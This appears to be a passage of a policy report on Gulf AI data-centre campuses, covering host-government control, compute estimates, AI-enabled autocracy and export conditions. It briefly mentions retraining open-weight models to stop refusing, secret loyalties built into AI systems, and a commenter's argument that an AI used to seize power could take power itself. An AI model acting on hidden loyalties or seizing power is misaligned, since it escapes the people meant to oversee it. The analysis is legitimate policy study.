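If the AI Futures Project is right, the Gulf will have well under 2 per cent of the world's compute when the crucial systems appear, and companies will almost certainly develop them in the United States. Aschenbrenner's fear that AGI would be born on a dictator's territory would then be out of date. The campuses could still matter soon afterwards, because a gigawatt that opened in 2028 could run such systems from its first day and would be worth far more to a ruler than a gigawatt is today. By then the US government would also know what the systems could do. Most of the 5 GW would still be unbuilt, so it could stop the later phases, but it would have very little time to decide.

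If Erdil's date is closer to right, today's chips will be obsolete long before the AI that critics fear arrives. If chips are replaced every three to five years, a data centre that opens in 2026 will need new ones about three or four times by 2040. The buildings, power lines, trained staff and companies would last longer and give the Gulf a head start, but its share of the world's AI compute in 2040 would depend mostly on chips that nobody has bought yet. Democracies would have time to build more compute of their own, but the US government would have to keep making sensible decisions about chips for the Gulf through at least three more presidential elections.

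The campuses look most dangerous if the balance of AI power is decided roughly between 2029 and 2034. By then the Gulf could have several gigawatts running, while the European and Asian projects that might reduce its share could still be waiting for grid connections. Its share of the world's AI compute would still probably be below 10 per cent. That could plausibly be enough to give a ruler more power over his own subjects, but it is much less plausible that it would give him power over the United States.

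## What control a host government has over AI run on its soil

A Gulf ruler with 2 per cent of the world's AI compute on his territory might be able to use all of that compute or almost none of it. Different parties can control the building and its power supply, the chips, the model weights, and the work the models do. Only the work gives a ruler more power over anyone, so control of the others matters to him as far as it helps him decide what work gets done.

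### Who holds what

At Stargate UAE, G42 and its subsidiary Khazna own the buildings, and state-owned utilities supply the electricity. Who owns the chips has been less settled. In October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 maintained that it could safely own advanced chips (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). A month later the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). G42's chief executive expected the company's first deliveries to bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE online (TNW), so G42 probably owns at least some of the chips that OpenAI will use. OpenAI keeps its model weights, and the American operators decide what runs on the machines.

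Microsoft has an older and stricter arrangement with G42. It runs its own cloud in a closed-off area of G42's buildings, under American licence conditions, and has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design to separate chips and weights from everything around them. Chavez describes a binding agreement between the two companies, with a joint compliance committee, financial penalties, and disputes sent to arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent.

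When G42 or Humain runs a site for itself, it holds the building and the chips and decides what they are used for. Washington has some visibility into G42's clusters because the company agreed to build a monitoring system to American specifications. An American official told Congress that the system was meant to confirm that nobody was using the clusters in breach of export rules. It should help catch a Chinese customer, but it might reveal nothing about an Emirati ministry using the same chips to watch the country's own residents, unless the export rules forbade that use.

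When a government owns the machines, no company stands between it and the AI running on them. Part of the Abu Dhabi project may end up this way. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials are considering putting the facilities that host the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The officials evidently expect the project to serve the armed forces, although nobody has announced who would operate those sites.

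| | American-operated site | Site run by G42 or Humain | Government's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Usually a state-backed company, with state utilities | G42 or Humain, with state utilities | The government |
| Chips | Varies: G42 probably owns some at Stargate UAE; AWS will use its own servers in Saudi Arabia | G42 or Humain, under American export conditions | The government, under the same conditions if the chips are American |
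| Model weights | The American developer | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | The same |
| Work | The American operator, within its contracts | G42 or Humain, and so in practice the ruler | The government |

### What a host can do short of seizure

Taxation is the mildest step a host government can take. The UAE now has a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies, according to BTI's *Overview United Arab Emirates*, part of a German foundation's index of how countries are governed. The tax raises revenue, and officials can offer relief from it in a negotiation, but it doesn't let them choose what a model does.

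Rules requiring local partners bring the host closer to control, because they put a company that answers to the ruler inside the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count such rules, along with inspections and pressure to share know-how, among the advantages of hosting compute. The UAE has allowed full foreign ownership in most industries since 2021, but still limits it in a few strategic ones, including defence and telecommunications. Since 2024, Saudi government bodies have, with some exceptions, refused contracts to foreign companies that have no regional headquarters in the kingdom. These rules add little at the AI campuses, because G42 and Humain are already the partners there. But the Saudi rule brings more foreign executives to Riyadh, where officials can put pressure on them in person.

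A host can also use its laws to demand data, one of the risks that Brookings lists. Gulf privacy law offers little protection against the state. The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data and the government bodies that process personal data, and the Saudi data protection law lets public bodies use personal data without consent for security purposes. An American operator also has to obey American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators demand data that the company stores abroad. The two governments could therefore give it conflicting orders.

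Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some of this power. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern the data in certain data centres, much as an embassy is treated. That would reassure customers, but the king could repeal the law by decree. In any case, access to data lets the host government spy on users by reading what they typed and what the model answered, but it doesn't provide a model that works for the government.

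For most government work, a host can reserve some of the AI capacity on its soil or buy it, which is easier than using coercion. G42's fifth of the UAE's chip imports is in effect such a reserve, and Abu Dhabi could ask for more each time an American company wants land and power for another phase. It can also sign contracts like any other customer. Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, and *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes uses that include issuing permits and handling investments.

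OpenAI could still refuse to help with repression, but Chavez warns that American companies might make concessions on human rights to keep their access to Gulf money and markets. An Emirati fund already owns part of OpenAI, and a customer this large may be able to get such concessions without making threats.

If a contract is not enough, a government can put pressure on individual employees. In the best-known Gulf case, according to American prosecutors, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in San Francisco in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about critics of the government. A jury convicted one in 2022, and the other had fled to Saudi Arabia. In Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, officials could also cancel an engineer's visa or stop him from leaving the country. One engineer under such pressure couldn't secretly run a large model for the state, but he might copy the weights or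 the keys that unlock them.

Cutting the power is a blunter threat. UAE officials can give orders to state utilities, and Saudi Arabia is building a similar position. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $373 million for substations and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of future capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). It would lend up to $293 million more for chips that need only about 25 MW. The grid connections could therefore serve about forty times the capacity these chips need, and foreign tenants may later depend on them. But cutting the power also erases the working copy of a model in the chips' memory and leaves any encrypted copy in storage locked.

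### Taking a site over

By law, both countries restrict the seizure of private property. Article 21 of the UAE's constitution lets the state take private property only for the public benefit, under the law and with just compensation. Under a Saudi investment law issued in August 2024, a seizure also requires a final court ruling, according to the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. The broker considers the risk of seizure low for foreign companies in the kingdom.

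The broker is probably right about the risk, but Saudi courts can't be the reason. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, and released most of them after they agreed to hand over assets, which the government valued at more than $100 billion in total. There were no public trials, and most of the detainees were Saudis. Foreign companies are safer because the crown prince wants their investment, but his priorities could change.

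A foreign investor may be able to take a dispute with the host government to a tribunal abroad. By early 2025 the UAE had signed more than 120 bilateral investment treaties, 96 of them in force, according to the OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties*. Such treaties usually prohibit unlawful expropriation, and most of the UAE's let an investor take the state to arbitration. The United States appears to have no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but an American company might gain protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that does. Most treaty-protected foreign investment in the UAE is covered by its agreements with Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg, and Mauritius, which suggests that many investors already route their money through financial centres.

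But a tribunal can usually award only money, and a ruler who wanted AI badly enough to seize it would probably accept paying the award. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, there may be little American property there to expropriate, and OpenAI and Oracle would instead have a claim for breach of contract.

If the police seized an American-run site, they would control the building within minutes, but the operator could still cancel the keys to the stored weights or delete the files remotely from the United States. Recent Nvidia chips can also protect a model while it is running. To get the weights, the government would have to act before the operator noticed or already have someone inside. If it succeeded, it would have one of the world's best models for a few months, until newer ones overtook it.

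If the host government failed to obtain the model, it would still have a building full of working chips. Its engineers would have to wipe the machines, install their own software and load a different model. G42 and Humain employ people to run clusters of this kind, so this would more likely take weeks than years. The chips would eventually need replacing, but they could do a great deal of work before then.

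A gradual takeover of a data centre may be a greater worry than a sudden raid. In the early 1970s four American oil companies owned Aramco. The Saudi government took 25 per cent in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974 and had bought the rest by 1980. It paid compensation, and the Americans kept helping to run the fields and buying the oil. A ruler could take over a data centre the same way, by taking a slightly larger share each time a contract is renewed, and Washington might never face one moment when it obviously had to respond.

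### Models that nobody has to seize

A government with chips has little need for OpenAI's weights, because it can download an open-weight model instead. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese and remain only months behind. Stealing a closed model would therefore give a government little more than a few months of progress.

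For some purposes, a host government might prefer an open-weight model to a closed one. The developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or see how the government uses it, and engineers can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. A government that wanted lists of disloyal citizens, for example, would find a slightly old model that complied more useful than a new one that refused.

American conditions might limit his choice. Chavez expects the chip licences to ban Chinese-origin technology, though it is unclear whether that would cover the weights of a Chinese model. Even if it did, he could still use American open-weight models. Humain plans to host those of Reflection AI, an American start-up, on infrastructure in the kingdom, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

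Both countries have also built their own models. The UAE's Falcon family comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, topped a widely used ranking of open models in September 2023. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so it did not need a giant campus at home. The institute has since concentrated on much smaller models.

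Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They built it by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A few months later, the university released a larger K2 model that it had trained from scratch. In Saudi Arabia, the state's data and AI authority started ALLaM, building partly on Meta's Llama 2, and Humain then took it over. Humain has since added products such as Humain Chat and Humain One, according to Arab News.

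Falcon, K2 and ALLaM are not leading models today. The strongest closed models come from American companies and the strongest open-weight models from Chinese companies. The Middle East Institute, which supports the Gulf's ambitions, nonetheless described the region in December 2025 as a consumer of AI that imports most of its models and tools. Building the three Gulf models has trained local engineers, and the models serve Arabic speakers. But a Gulf government that wanted the best model it could run without anyone's permission would currently choose a foreign one.

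### What 100,000 chips could run

To estimate roughly what such a government would have, suppose it had unrestricted use of 100,000 GB300 chips, about as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold. Suppose it then loaded an open-weight model with a trillion weights, the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025.

The compressed weights take up about 600 gigabytes. The chips come in racks of 72, and each rack has around 20,000 gigabytes of fast memory, so each of the roughly 1,400 racks could hold the whole model. One set of weights can handle many jobs at once. Each job has its own instructions and notes and behaves like a separate worker, so a "copy" here means one job.

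Models generate text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that its service generated 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025 on about 1,800 older Nvidia chips. That is roughly 1,000 tokens per chip per second, including the time spent processing users' input. A GB300 is at least 2.5 times as fast, but an agent on a long task has to process much more text than a chatbot, which slows it down. This estimate assumes that the two effects cancel out and each new chip also generates 1,000 tokens a second.

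The whole cluster then generates 100 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, 2 million copies can run at once. Each copy would have about 14 gigabytes of memory for its context, enough for around 200,000 tokens in a model with Kimi K2's design.

Converting this into human work is much harder, because it depends on how many tokens a model has to generate to do what a skilled person does in an hour, including reasoning, failed attempts and checks. The cluster generates 360 billion tokens an hour and runs 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40.

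| Tokens written per hour of skilled human work | Full-time workers the cluster would equal |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 million |
| 1 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 million | 150,000 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At 1.5 million workers, the UAE government would have added the equivalent of more than a tenth of the country's population, all doing computer-based work. The Saudi state would have the equivalent of about 500,000 workers with the 35,000 chips that Humain had permission to buy in November 2025.

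Copies of an AI model could write software, translate, or read intercepted messages all night, but they couldn't arrest anyone or repair a drone. They would also tend to share the same weaknesses, so if one copy can't do a task, a million may not be able to either.

### Use without leadership

Running a model on this scale would not enable a government to build the next one, which takes more than chips. Falcon 180B took about 7 million hours of chip time in 2023. On paper, 100,000 GB300s, each roughly eight times as fast as the chips used for Falcon, could repeat that in about nine hours, but the result would be a 2023 model. The leading companies also rely on unpublished methods, large numbers of failed experiments, and a fairly small group of sought-after researchers. Abu Dhabi had money and good chips in 2023 and has since lost ground, which suggests that money and chips are not enough.

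A ruler could put some of his 2 million copies to work on AI research. This is the best reason to doubt that he would stay behind, because AI can increasingly help design its successors. But the leading companies can do the same with better models and more chips, and Amodei worries that this loop could give whoever is ahead a runaway advantage. If so, the Gulf's own models would fall further behind the best ones even as they improved every year.

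The ruler could also wait for someone else to publish a better open-weight model and download that. This has worked well so far, but it depends on decisions made in other countries, and TNW reports that China has been weighing export controls on its own models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights and nobody replaced them, a Gulf government would keep the models it had already downloaded but have to improve them alone. That would weaken its position against other states quite quickly, though probably not its control over its own residents.

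### Which arrangements make premise 2 true

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that a host government can eventually control a data centre, whoever owns or operates it. Saudi Arabia already has that control over Humain's AI factories. The UAE nearly has it over the clusters that G42 runs for itself, although American monitoring might make some uses risky.

The UAE's ruler does not currently control the AI run at Stargate UAE, but he could fairly easily gain control of AI there. Americans hold the model weights and decide what work is done, while an Emirati company holds the buildings and probably the chips. The ruler could get the chips by breaking a contract or declining to renew one, then run an open-weight model on them. If American companies bought a majority of G42, a takeover would be more expensive and more visible because it would mean seizing American property.

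A host government has the least control where an American company runs its own chips, controls physical access to them, and can take disputes to a foreign tribunal. Microsoft's area inside G42's buildings comes closest to this arrangement, and the AWS zone in Saudi Arabia might too, depending on terms the companies haven't published. The host could still shut down such a site or seize it by force, but it would have to act openly against a large American company, for chips it might be able to buy anyway.

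The split of chips between G42 and American companies therefore matters more than the total in the country. If G42 kept its one-fifth share when the Abu Dhabi project reached 5 GW, it would run about 500,000 chips, five times as many as in the example above. On the middle assumption, those chips could do the work of more than 7 million people, even if Gulf rulers never used the machines that American companies operate.

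## What large-scale AI would change for a hereditary ruler

The more the people who work for a ruler constrain him today, the more several million extra AI workers would strengthen him. No formal institution in the UAE or Saudi Arabia constrains the ruler, but he can't read every message, fly every aircraft or run every ministry himself. The people he needs for these jobs can refuse, work slowly, leave the country or help a cousin replace him.

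### Whom a ruler needs today

Dictators who are forced from power are usually removed by insiders, such as generals and ministers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who left office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik left out rulers who died in office or handed over to an heir, so the figures don't show how often kings are overthrown, but they suggest that insiders are the main threat to a king's rule.

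Even a popular uprising may depend on insiders. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd of about 100,000. When the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days.

Svolik argues that a dictator rarely has enough resources to rule alone, so he shares power with allies, but no court can make him keep the bargain. The allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that legislatures and parties can help a dictatorship share power only when backed by such a threat. A ruler who succeeds in several power grabs may leave his allies too weak to stop the next one. Svolik calls such a ruler an "established" autocrat, as opposed to a "contested" one.

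A Gulf ruler's allies are mostly his relatives. *All in the Family* (Herb, 1999) calls the Gulf states dynastic monarchies, in which the ruling family fills the most important offices and its members can help a ruler keep power or take it from him. Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964. In 1966 Abu Dhabi's ruling family, with British support, replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the father of the UAE's current president.

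In Saudi Arabia, the royal family's check on the king has largely disappeared. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg 2026), a study for the German research institute SWP, reports that a dozen or more princes made the main decisions by consensus in the decades before 2015, so the king was not an absolute ruler in practice. Mohammed bin Salman then removed his rivals one at a time. By November 2017 he controlled the defence and interior ministries and the National Guard, and therefore all the country's armed forces.

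The princes of the Allegiance Council, which advises the king on the succession, backed his promotion to crown prince by 31 of 34 votes, according to BloombergQuint's *Then There Was One* (2017). The vote is weak evidence of what the family thought. Jane Kinninmont of the think tank Chatham House pointed out in the same article that a disgruntled prince would probably avoid taking risks after seeing such a powerful man fall overnight.

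Mohammed bin Salman did all this without advanced AI, so less of this family check is left for AI to remove in Saudi Arabia, though AI could stop it from coming back. More of the check remains in Abu Dhabi, where the president's brothers still hold several of the most powerful posts.

### What oil has already changed

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments look after their people because people produce taxable income and can threaten a government's hold on power. AI that does people's jobs would remove the first reason and weaken the second. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly.

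The Gulf monarchies are a useful test of this argument because oil ended most of their dependence on citizens' work decades ago. Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) defined a rentier state as one that lives largely on income from abroad, with only a few people working to produce that income and the government receiving most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2 to 3 per cent of the workforce produced and distributed the oil wealth, and oil provided more than 90 per cent of government revenue. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid almost no tax were much less inclined to demand a say in government.

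Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered three possible reasons: oil can pay for low taxes and patronage, it can pay for the police, and it can make a country rich without the education and new kinds of work that usually promote democracy. Large-scale AI could plausibly have all three effects.

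By contrast, *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. It is therefore uncertain whether oil makes countries authoritarian. But Drago and Laine's argument requires only that a ruler can govern for decades without living off his citizens' work, as rulers in the Gulf have done.

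Most Emirati citizens work for the state. *The Wages of Oil*, a book by Herb, puts the share at 88 per cent in 2008. Herb describes these jobs as partly a way to hand out oil money. In the richest Gulf states, the number of new posts depends on how many citizens graduate rather than on how much work there is to do. A UAE minister estimated in 2006 that government employees worked 180 days a year and private employees 275. Foreigners do most of the private work. Herb (2009) argues in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* that citizens of the very rich oil states have little immediate stake in the rest of the economy, since it pays little tax and employs few of them. Citizens would have little immediate stake in a data centre campus for the same reasons.

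The UAE gives its citizens free health care, free education and help with housing even though it has little need to tax their work, so taxable work cannot be the main reason for a government to care about its people. Drago and Laine discuss a similar puzzle, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler, like most of the Gulf monarchs, faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state to prevent it.

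Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can always go back on such a bargain. They also expect AI to help the state spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. Their reply may well be right, but it shifts the argument from income to the threat of revolt. In the Gulf, the danger from AI depends much more on how it affects rulers' fear of revolt than on how it affects the tax base.

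Emirati rulers might go on paying their citizens even if they no longer feared them. There are only about a million Emiratis, and the state's investment funds could support them for a long time. Citizens would lose their bargaining power first, and might never lose the payments. Saudi Arabia has about 19 million citizens and can't afford to be so generous. Steinberg reports persistently high youth unemployment and warns that the kingdom could soon face new domestic crises. AI that took over office work would make unemployment worse, so the crown prince has a reason to introduce it slowly, at least until he is confident that his security forces could cope with any unrest that followed.

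### How AI could replace each kind of help

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, because they would no longer need thousands of others to cooperate. They describe three main dangers: a leader could have AI systems built to be loyal to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. They think such a seizure of power could happen even in an established democracy.

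A Gulf ruler already has legal authority, so he would not need a coup. But he has no guarantee that people will carry out his orders, and AI could reduce that uncertainty.

Surveillance is the easiest work to hand over to AI, because listening and reading require no robots. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people. The same ratio in the UAE would take about 61,000 officers. If each chip did the work of 15 people, the middle estimate for Stargate UAE, about 4,000 chips could do the work of that many officers, give or take a factor of ten. Much of what the Stasi did, such as following people and searching their homes, had to be done in person. But listening and reading on the Stasi's scale would probably need only a small part of one data centre.

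An AI agent running on a retrained open-weight model would be much less likely than a human spy to tell journalists about a ruler's hacking programme. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had worked in Abu Dhabi on Project Raven, a hacking programme that targeted activists and foreign governments. One of them, Lori Stroud, said she turned against it when she found that it was also targeting Americans, and she told reporters what she knew. In 2021 three others agreed to pay $1.68 million to settle American criminal charges. Anwar Gargash, then the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, said that the country had to protect itself and did not target Americans or friendly states.

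AI could also make a ruler less dependent on officials. A clerk who dislikes an order can lose a file or warn the person it concerns, but no clerk has that chance if software freezes the bank account or cancels the residence permit. The state wouldn't have to dismiss anyone. Many of its employees already have little to do, so it could keep paying them and stop letting them handle anything important.

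Soldiers and police are much harder to replace, because their work requires a physical presence on the streets. Replacing them depends more on drones and robots than on compute, and neither country has an automated force that could hold a capital. But a ruler may not need to replace the whole army. Svolik argues that a ruler's allies hesitate to rebel when they are unsure of winning, so a few thousand loyal men with autonomous drones might be enough to deter a general from rebelling.

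A prince's leverage comes largely from the men he commands. In 1964 the Saudi National Guard, under Prince Abdullah, sided with the princes who deposed King Saud. If the guard's weapons had worked only on the king's orders, Abdullah's command would have given him little leverage.

Family rivalry could also work against a ruler. The president of the UAE lets his brother Tahnoun control G42, and with it a large stock of AI, though the two may trust each other completely. Saudi kings once put the army and the National Guard under different branches of the family to balance power within it. A ruler who thought the same way about compute might divide it among relatives, giving each some power to resist him.

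A ruler who automated his army and bureaucracy would still need engineers, though far fewer than the soldiers and clerks he could do without. Most of them would probably be foreigners, and any one of them might be able to make the AI secretly loyal to someone else. The ruler would also have to trust the AI itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the coups report, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI can't easily use people to control the AI at the same time, which makes it easier for the AI to take power itself. A cautious ruler might keep many people in his service for this reason alone.

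### Foreign residents and investors

Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population. They have no vote and the government can deport them, but they can also leave, which gives them some collective influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the war with Iran led some data centre developers to relax their rules on working in person, and that salaries in the region may have to include hazard pay. A government that frightened foreign residents as much as the war did would presumably have to pay them more too.

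AI could reduce the need for foreign accountants and programmers well before it reduced the need for builders. It can't replace foreigners as customers. Dubai's economy relies on people who buy flats and stay in hotels, and on companies that trust it with their money. This dependence is probably the strongest restraint on how the UAE treats its foreign residents. It protects citizens less, since a foreign bank may be willing to operate in a country that jails dissidents as long as its own staff are safe.

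Saudi Arabia wants the same investors. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, many foreign executives stayed away from the kingdom's investment conference that month, but a good number were back a year later.

### Power abroad

Both states can afford nearly any weapon the United States will sell them, but they have trouble finding people to use those weapons. The UAE's armed forces number roughly 65,000. In September 2015 a single missile in Yemen killed more than 50 Emirati soldiers, the worst military loss in the country's history. The UAE has only about a million citizens, so many of them would have known one of the families. The country had introduced conscription the year before. It also hired foreigners, and *The New York Times* reported in November 2015 that it had sent about 450 Latin American troops, most of them Colombian, to fight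 in Yemen.

AI would help most with military jobs that need skill but few people, such as analysing intelligence, breaking into networks, planning supplies and flying drones. It could also do some of the engineering for the arms industries that both countries are trying to build. But the countries would still need to make or import the drones. Iran has also shown that it can hit Emirati data centres, so an army that relied on a few of them would have an obvious weak point.

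The advantage would also depend on the opponent. If machines did more of the fighting and thinking, population would matter less and money more, which would help small rich states against large poor ones. The UAE would gain on Iran, which has about 90 million people, and would have much more influence in places like Sudan or Yemen. It wouldn't gain on the United States or China, which will have far more compute and better models. AI would therefore probably make the Gulf states stronger in their region without making them great powers.

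Large-scale AI could also make a war easier to continue, because a government would lose drones instead of soldiers. Rulers who don't face elections care about soldiers' deaths too, and the UAE withdrew most of its troops from Yemen in 2019, when the war was going badly and its allies were under growing criticism.

### How the two governments have used their discretion

King Salman and his son, then 29 and two months into his job as defence minister, decided to bomb Yemen in March 2015. In 2018 experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition had hit markets, weddings, funerals and medical facilities, and that people in the governments of Yemen, Saudi Arabia and the UAE might have committed war crimes. They found that the Houthis, the movement the coalition was fighting, might have committed war crimes too.

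The coalition replied that it had intervened at the request of Yemen's recognised government and that the experts' report contained inaccuracies. It investigated some strikes itself. In August 2018 a coalition strike hit a school bus and killed at least 40 children. The coalition first called the strike a legitimate military action, then admitted mistakes three weeks later. In 2021 the Human Rights Council voted 21 to 18 against renewing the experts' mandate.

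The UAE's part in Sudan's civil war is harder to establish, though there is strong evidence that it supported the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts described as credible the reports that cargo flights from the UAE had brought weapons to the RSF through eastern Chad. A year later the United States concluded that the RSF had committed genocide. The UAE denies sending weapons and says the flights carried aid and equipment for a field hospital. It also says the panel's next report made no findings against it. No court has tested the evidence. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE in May 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction.

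In both wars a few men made the decisions, and no parliament could make them explain why. Someone who objected could lose his position, as the 2017 blockade of Qatar shows. According to Steinberg, Mohammed bin Nayef, then crown prince, is said to have opposed the blockade and opened a secret channel to Qatar's ruler. Within weeks, Mohammed bin Salman had replaced him.

Both governments have also backed down. They ended their blockade of Qatar in January 2021. Saudi Arabia did not strike back in 2019 after an attack it blamed on Iran shut down half of Saudi oil production, and it restored relations with Tehran in 2023. It has largely kept to a truce with the Houthis since April 2022. In December 2025, Saudi aircraft hit what Riyadh called an Emirati arms shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla. The UAE denied that the cargo included weapons, but it announced the same day that it would withdraw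 its remaining forces from Yemen.

These rulers did not act recklessly, but in most of these cases they backed down because continuing had become expensive or dangerous, and AI could make some future conflicts cheaper. Even if the present rulers have learned from Yemen, their successors may not share that caution.

Elected governments are not blameless either. The United States sold the coalition many of its bombs and refuelled its aircraft until November 2018. Congress voted in 2019 to end American involvement in the war, but President Trump vetoed the resolution. An American president with a loyal AI army would be more dangerous to the world than any Gulf ruler, because his army would be much larger. But he would first have to get past courts, a legislature, the press and an election. These checks might fail, and Davidson and colleagues fear they would, but Saudi Arabia has none that could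 stop the king.

### Who inherits the machines

Svolik begins his book with Bashar al-Assad, who was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the chosen heir, died in a car crash in 1994. Assad became president of Syria in 2000 and later fought a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. He fell in December 2024, less than two weeks after a rebel offensive began, largely because his soldiers stopped fighting for him.

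Syria is an extreme case, and Gulf families have generally chosen more carefully. For decades the Saudi throne passed among the founder's sons, and the leading princes could pass over a candidate they thought unfit. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2017, Perry Cammack described the crown as going to the "worthiest surviving sons". This method produced kings who were old and often ill, but by the time a man became king, his relatives had watched him run something for thirty years.

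Both states are now moving towards passing power from father to son. King Salman of Saudi Arabia made his son crown prince in 2017. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who succeeded his half-brother as president of the UAE, named his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023. Sheikh Khaled has held senior security and government posts, so his family has some basis for judging him. Outsiders have much less, and nobody can know how he would behave without a superior.

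If AI becomes decisive around 2030, the men who signed the chip deals will probably still be in charge. Sheikh Mohamed will turn 79 in 2040, so his successor matters more under a slower forecast. Mohammed bin Salman will turn 55 that year and could rule for decades more, so his heir may still be at school.

A new ruler is usually weakest in his first months, when he still has to win over generals and relatives who owe him nothing. This is also when the family can most easily stop a bad choice of ruler. If the security forces ran largely on AI that obeyed whoever held the office, they would obey an heir from his first day, even if his relatives thought little of him.

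The same system would also create a problem if a ruler were alive but unable to govern. King Fahd had a stroke in 1995 and stayed on the throne for ten more years, while Crown Prince Abdullah ran the country with the other senior princes. If the state had been automated, whoever had the king's passwords might have held the most power during those years.

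## Whether export conditions can bind later governments

A ruler who inherits a campus will also inherit the American export conditions on its chips. Export conditions are requirements about use, access, security or ownership that a government attaches to its permission to export something. Premise 5 of the critics' argument is that these conditions will eventually fail. The record since May 2025 supports this premise because the US government has itself loosened the conditions, although there are no reports that either Gulf state has broken them.

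### What it takes to bind

A condition can bind a later government only if it has legal force, so that ignoring it is a breach and not just a change of policy. The supplier also needs a way to detect the breach, a penalty that is still effective years after signing, and someone in its government willing to impose that penalty. Negotiators tend to assume this willingness because they want to enforce the terms themselves, but their successors may not.

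Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. A promise isn't credible when the side making it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard account, James Fearon asks why states fight when war is so destructive that both sides could nearly always do better by agreeing in advance on the division that fighting would produce. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't convincingly promise not to use that power later, because no court or police force can make it keep its word.

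Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a showdown would cost each of them 5. The weaker state could expect to win 20 in a showdown today, but 60 in five years. The stronger state would get 80 minus 5, or 75, from a showdown now. If it waits, it can hope to keep at most 45, because its opponent could by then get 55 from a showdown and will refuse anything less. The weaker state might sincerely offer to accept 20 forever, but in five years it would have good reason to ask for more. So the stronger state does better by acting now.

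Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In the example, power shifts by 40 while a showdown would waste only 10. If the shift had been smaller than the waste, the two states could have found a settlement that both would keep. The rising state could also solve the problem by transferring at least 30 to the other state in advance.

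The Gulf states have money to offer, but the UAE plans to spread its $1.4 trillion investment in the United States over ten years, so the money would arrive alongside the chips, not before them. Money invested there would also do nothing for people living under an Emirati or Saudi ruler.

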